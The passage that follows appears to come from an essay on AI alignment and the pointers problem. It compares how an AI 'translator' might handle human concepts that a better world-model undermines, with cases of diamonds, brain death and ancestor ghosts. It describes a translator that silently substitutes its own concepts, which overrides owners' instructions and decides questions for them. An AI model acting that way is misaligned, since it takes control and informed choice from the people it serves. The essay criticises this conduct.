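In the rebuild, preservation gives the owner an accurate answer but little help. Partial denotation gives the same result, since the old concept is divided between the structure and the atoms. Substitution at least produces a decision, and structure is a better choice than atoms, because if the diamond were a particular collection of atoms, the owner would have a different diamond after every polishing. But if an insurance policy covers the loss of "the diamond", a translator that picks structure without saying so has also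 decided the claim in the insurer's favour.

The third policy gives the owner and the insurer the facts they need to argue about the claim. Doctors did something similar when mechanical ventilators became effective, a case that Hopster and Löhr (2023) describe in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*. By the 1960s, some patients with severe brain injuries showed no significant brain activity but could keep breathing indefinitely on a ventilator. The concept of death didn't settle whether they were alive, and doctors didn't know whether they could take organs for transplant or whether switching off the ventilator would be killing. The solution was a new concept, brain death, with its own rules for treating patients.

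Hopster and Löhr argue that this did not improve the concept of death itself but restored the old set of concepts' lost ability to clearly separate the living from the dead. They call this adaptation and contrast it with projects like Haslanger's, which aim to improve a concept. "Laboratory-grown diamond" is similar because it adds a distinction that nobody needed in 1956.

Almost any everyday concept looks crude next to a detailed physical model, so a translator that reported every flaw would produce too many useless warnings. An owner who asks about a chair doesn't want to be told that chairs are not fundamental. The translator could report only the cases where the old concept and the best revision give different answers. If they agree in 9,990 of 10,000 checks, the owner receives ten reports, and any swap would be among them. However, the translator would still choose which revision to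 compare with the old concept.

### People who care about ghosts

Wentworth's example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy is harder, because there is nothing for the concept to refer to. Demski makes the example more demanding. You and almost everyone you know try to please the ghosts of your ancestors, and this is how you explain why people should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives. Then you learn that there are no ghosts. *The Pointers Problem* lists three ways you might react:

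- You drop the explanations but keep the values, so you still think lying is wrong.
- You drop every value that you had explained through ghosts and keep only the rest, such as pleasure, beauty and dancing.
- You keep some of those values and drop others, perhaps by asking which ones you would have held anyway.

In Demski's final version, you also wouldn't trust your own reaction. Even an AI that could predict it perfectly would be unable to identify the right reaction. You would want to know what you would think if you were wiser, which leads back to judgement after reflection.

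Suppose you ask the translator whether your ancestors are pleased with you. If it preserves the concept and answers "no", it is strictly correct because there are no ghosts, but you would take it to mean that your ancestors are angry. If it substitutes the question "Have you lived by your family's traditions?", it could answer "yes". This keeps the concept's function of encouraging honesty, but it hides the fact that there are no ghosts and decides how to respond to that fact before you can.

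The third policy does best here. The translator would tell you that ghosts don't exist, so none are pleased or angry, and could then describe how your conduct compares with the tradition. This may be painful to hear, and the translator's wording could influence which reaction you have, but you would at least know that you had something to decide.

A commenter on Demski's post doubts the problem is serious. Most of a person's motives don't depend on a belief in ghosts, so someone who loses the belief will probably keep protecting their family. This is plausible for most people, but it doesn't help the translator answer the question about the ancestors.

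### The cases for keeping and for revising

People write their instructions, contracts and laws in the concepts they already have. Suppose an owner has told the vault to call the police whenever the diamond leaves. If a translator substitutes the lattice concept, the vault won't call them after a swap. The instruction's wording hasn't changed, but it no longer does what the owner intended. Substituting a concept without telling the owner takes away some of their control, even if the new concept is better.

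Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, support keeping human concepts for a related reason. They argue that AI systems need to share people's concepts before anyone can align the systems with people's values. For example, a young child may think a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. The child and an adult will then find it hard to agree on how to share the juice fairly, although both want to be fair.

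The example also supports revising the child's concept. An adult who adopted it would divide the juice unequally, so it makes more sense to teach the child about volume. Demski similarly thinks that an AI should fail gracefully when no good translation exists, instead of using the best one available.

A concept that people keep too long can mislead them even when every answer is correct. Someone who learned GIA's color scale from mined diamonds might take a D grade as a sign that a stone is rare. If the stone was grown in a laboratory, that inference could be wrong even though the grade is accurate.

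### Concepts that nobody chose

Machine learning can change a concept without anyone intending it. People call animals "wolves" without following an exact rule, but a classifier trained on their labels does follow one. Rane and colleagues mention a classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background. This exact rule matched people's labels as long as the wolves stood in snow. Training changed the concept, as conceptual engineering does, but nobody assessed the new concept before using it.

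Language models can also help people assess a concept before they adopt it. In 2023, Bradley Allen had language models apply proposed definitions, including Haslanger's definition of a woman and the astronomers' definition of a planet, to entries in a public database. The reasons the models generated for their classifications helped expose problems in the definitions or the data. A vault owner could use the same method to see which past answers would have changed under a lattice definition.

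### Who gets to decide

If a translator preserves human concepts, the people who use them decide when to change them. This may be one person, such as the owner of an heirloom, or a group, such as the legislators responsible for a law. If the translator substitutes improved concepts, whoever designs or trains it makes that decision instead. Carnap would judge the new concept by how well it serves a scientific purpose and Haslanger by whether it promotes justice, but neither test gives the designer authority over someone else's instructions.

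*What's Wrong With “Conceptual Amelioration”?* (2026) criticises projects like Haslanger's, partly because they often don't plausibly explain how the proposed change would happen. A translator that many people rely on could avoid this problem by changing how a word works without persuading anyone. This would make substitution more effective but harder to justify.

The FTC's revision shows a more legitimate way to change a concept. The commission published its proposals and collected comments during six years of exchanges with the industry, then announced a 5–0 vote (FTC, 2018). Dealers who disagree with the result are already lobbying to change it at the next review, planned for 2028.

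Answering and reporting leaves the final decision with the person who asked, though the translator still influences it through what it reports. Demski holds that people get to say what would count as a better model of the things they care about, but can reasonably conclude that someone else has one. For example, you might trust an outstanding psychiatrist to judge how depressed you are better than you can. An owner could likewise let the translator use the lattice concept for the workshop's cutting stones but insist on the old one for Grandmother's diamond.
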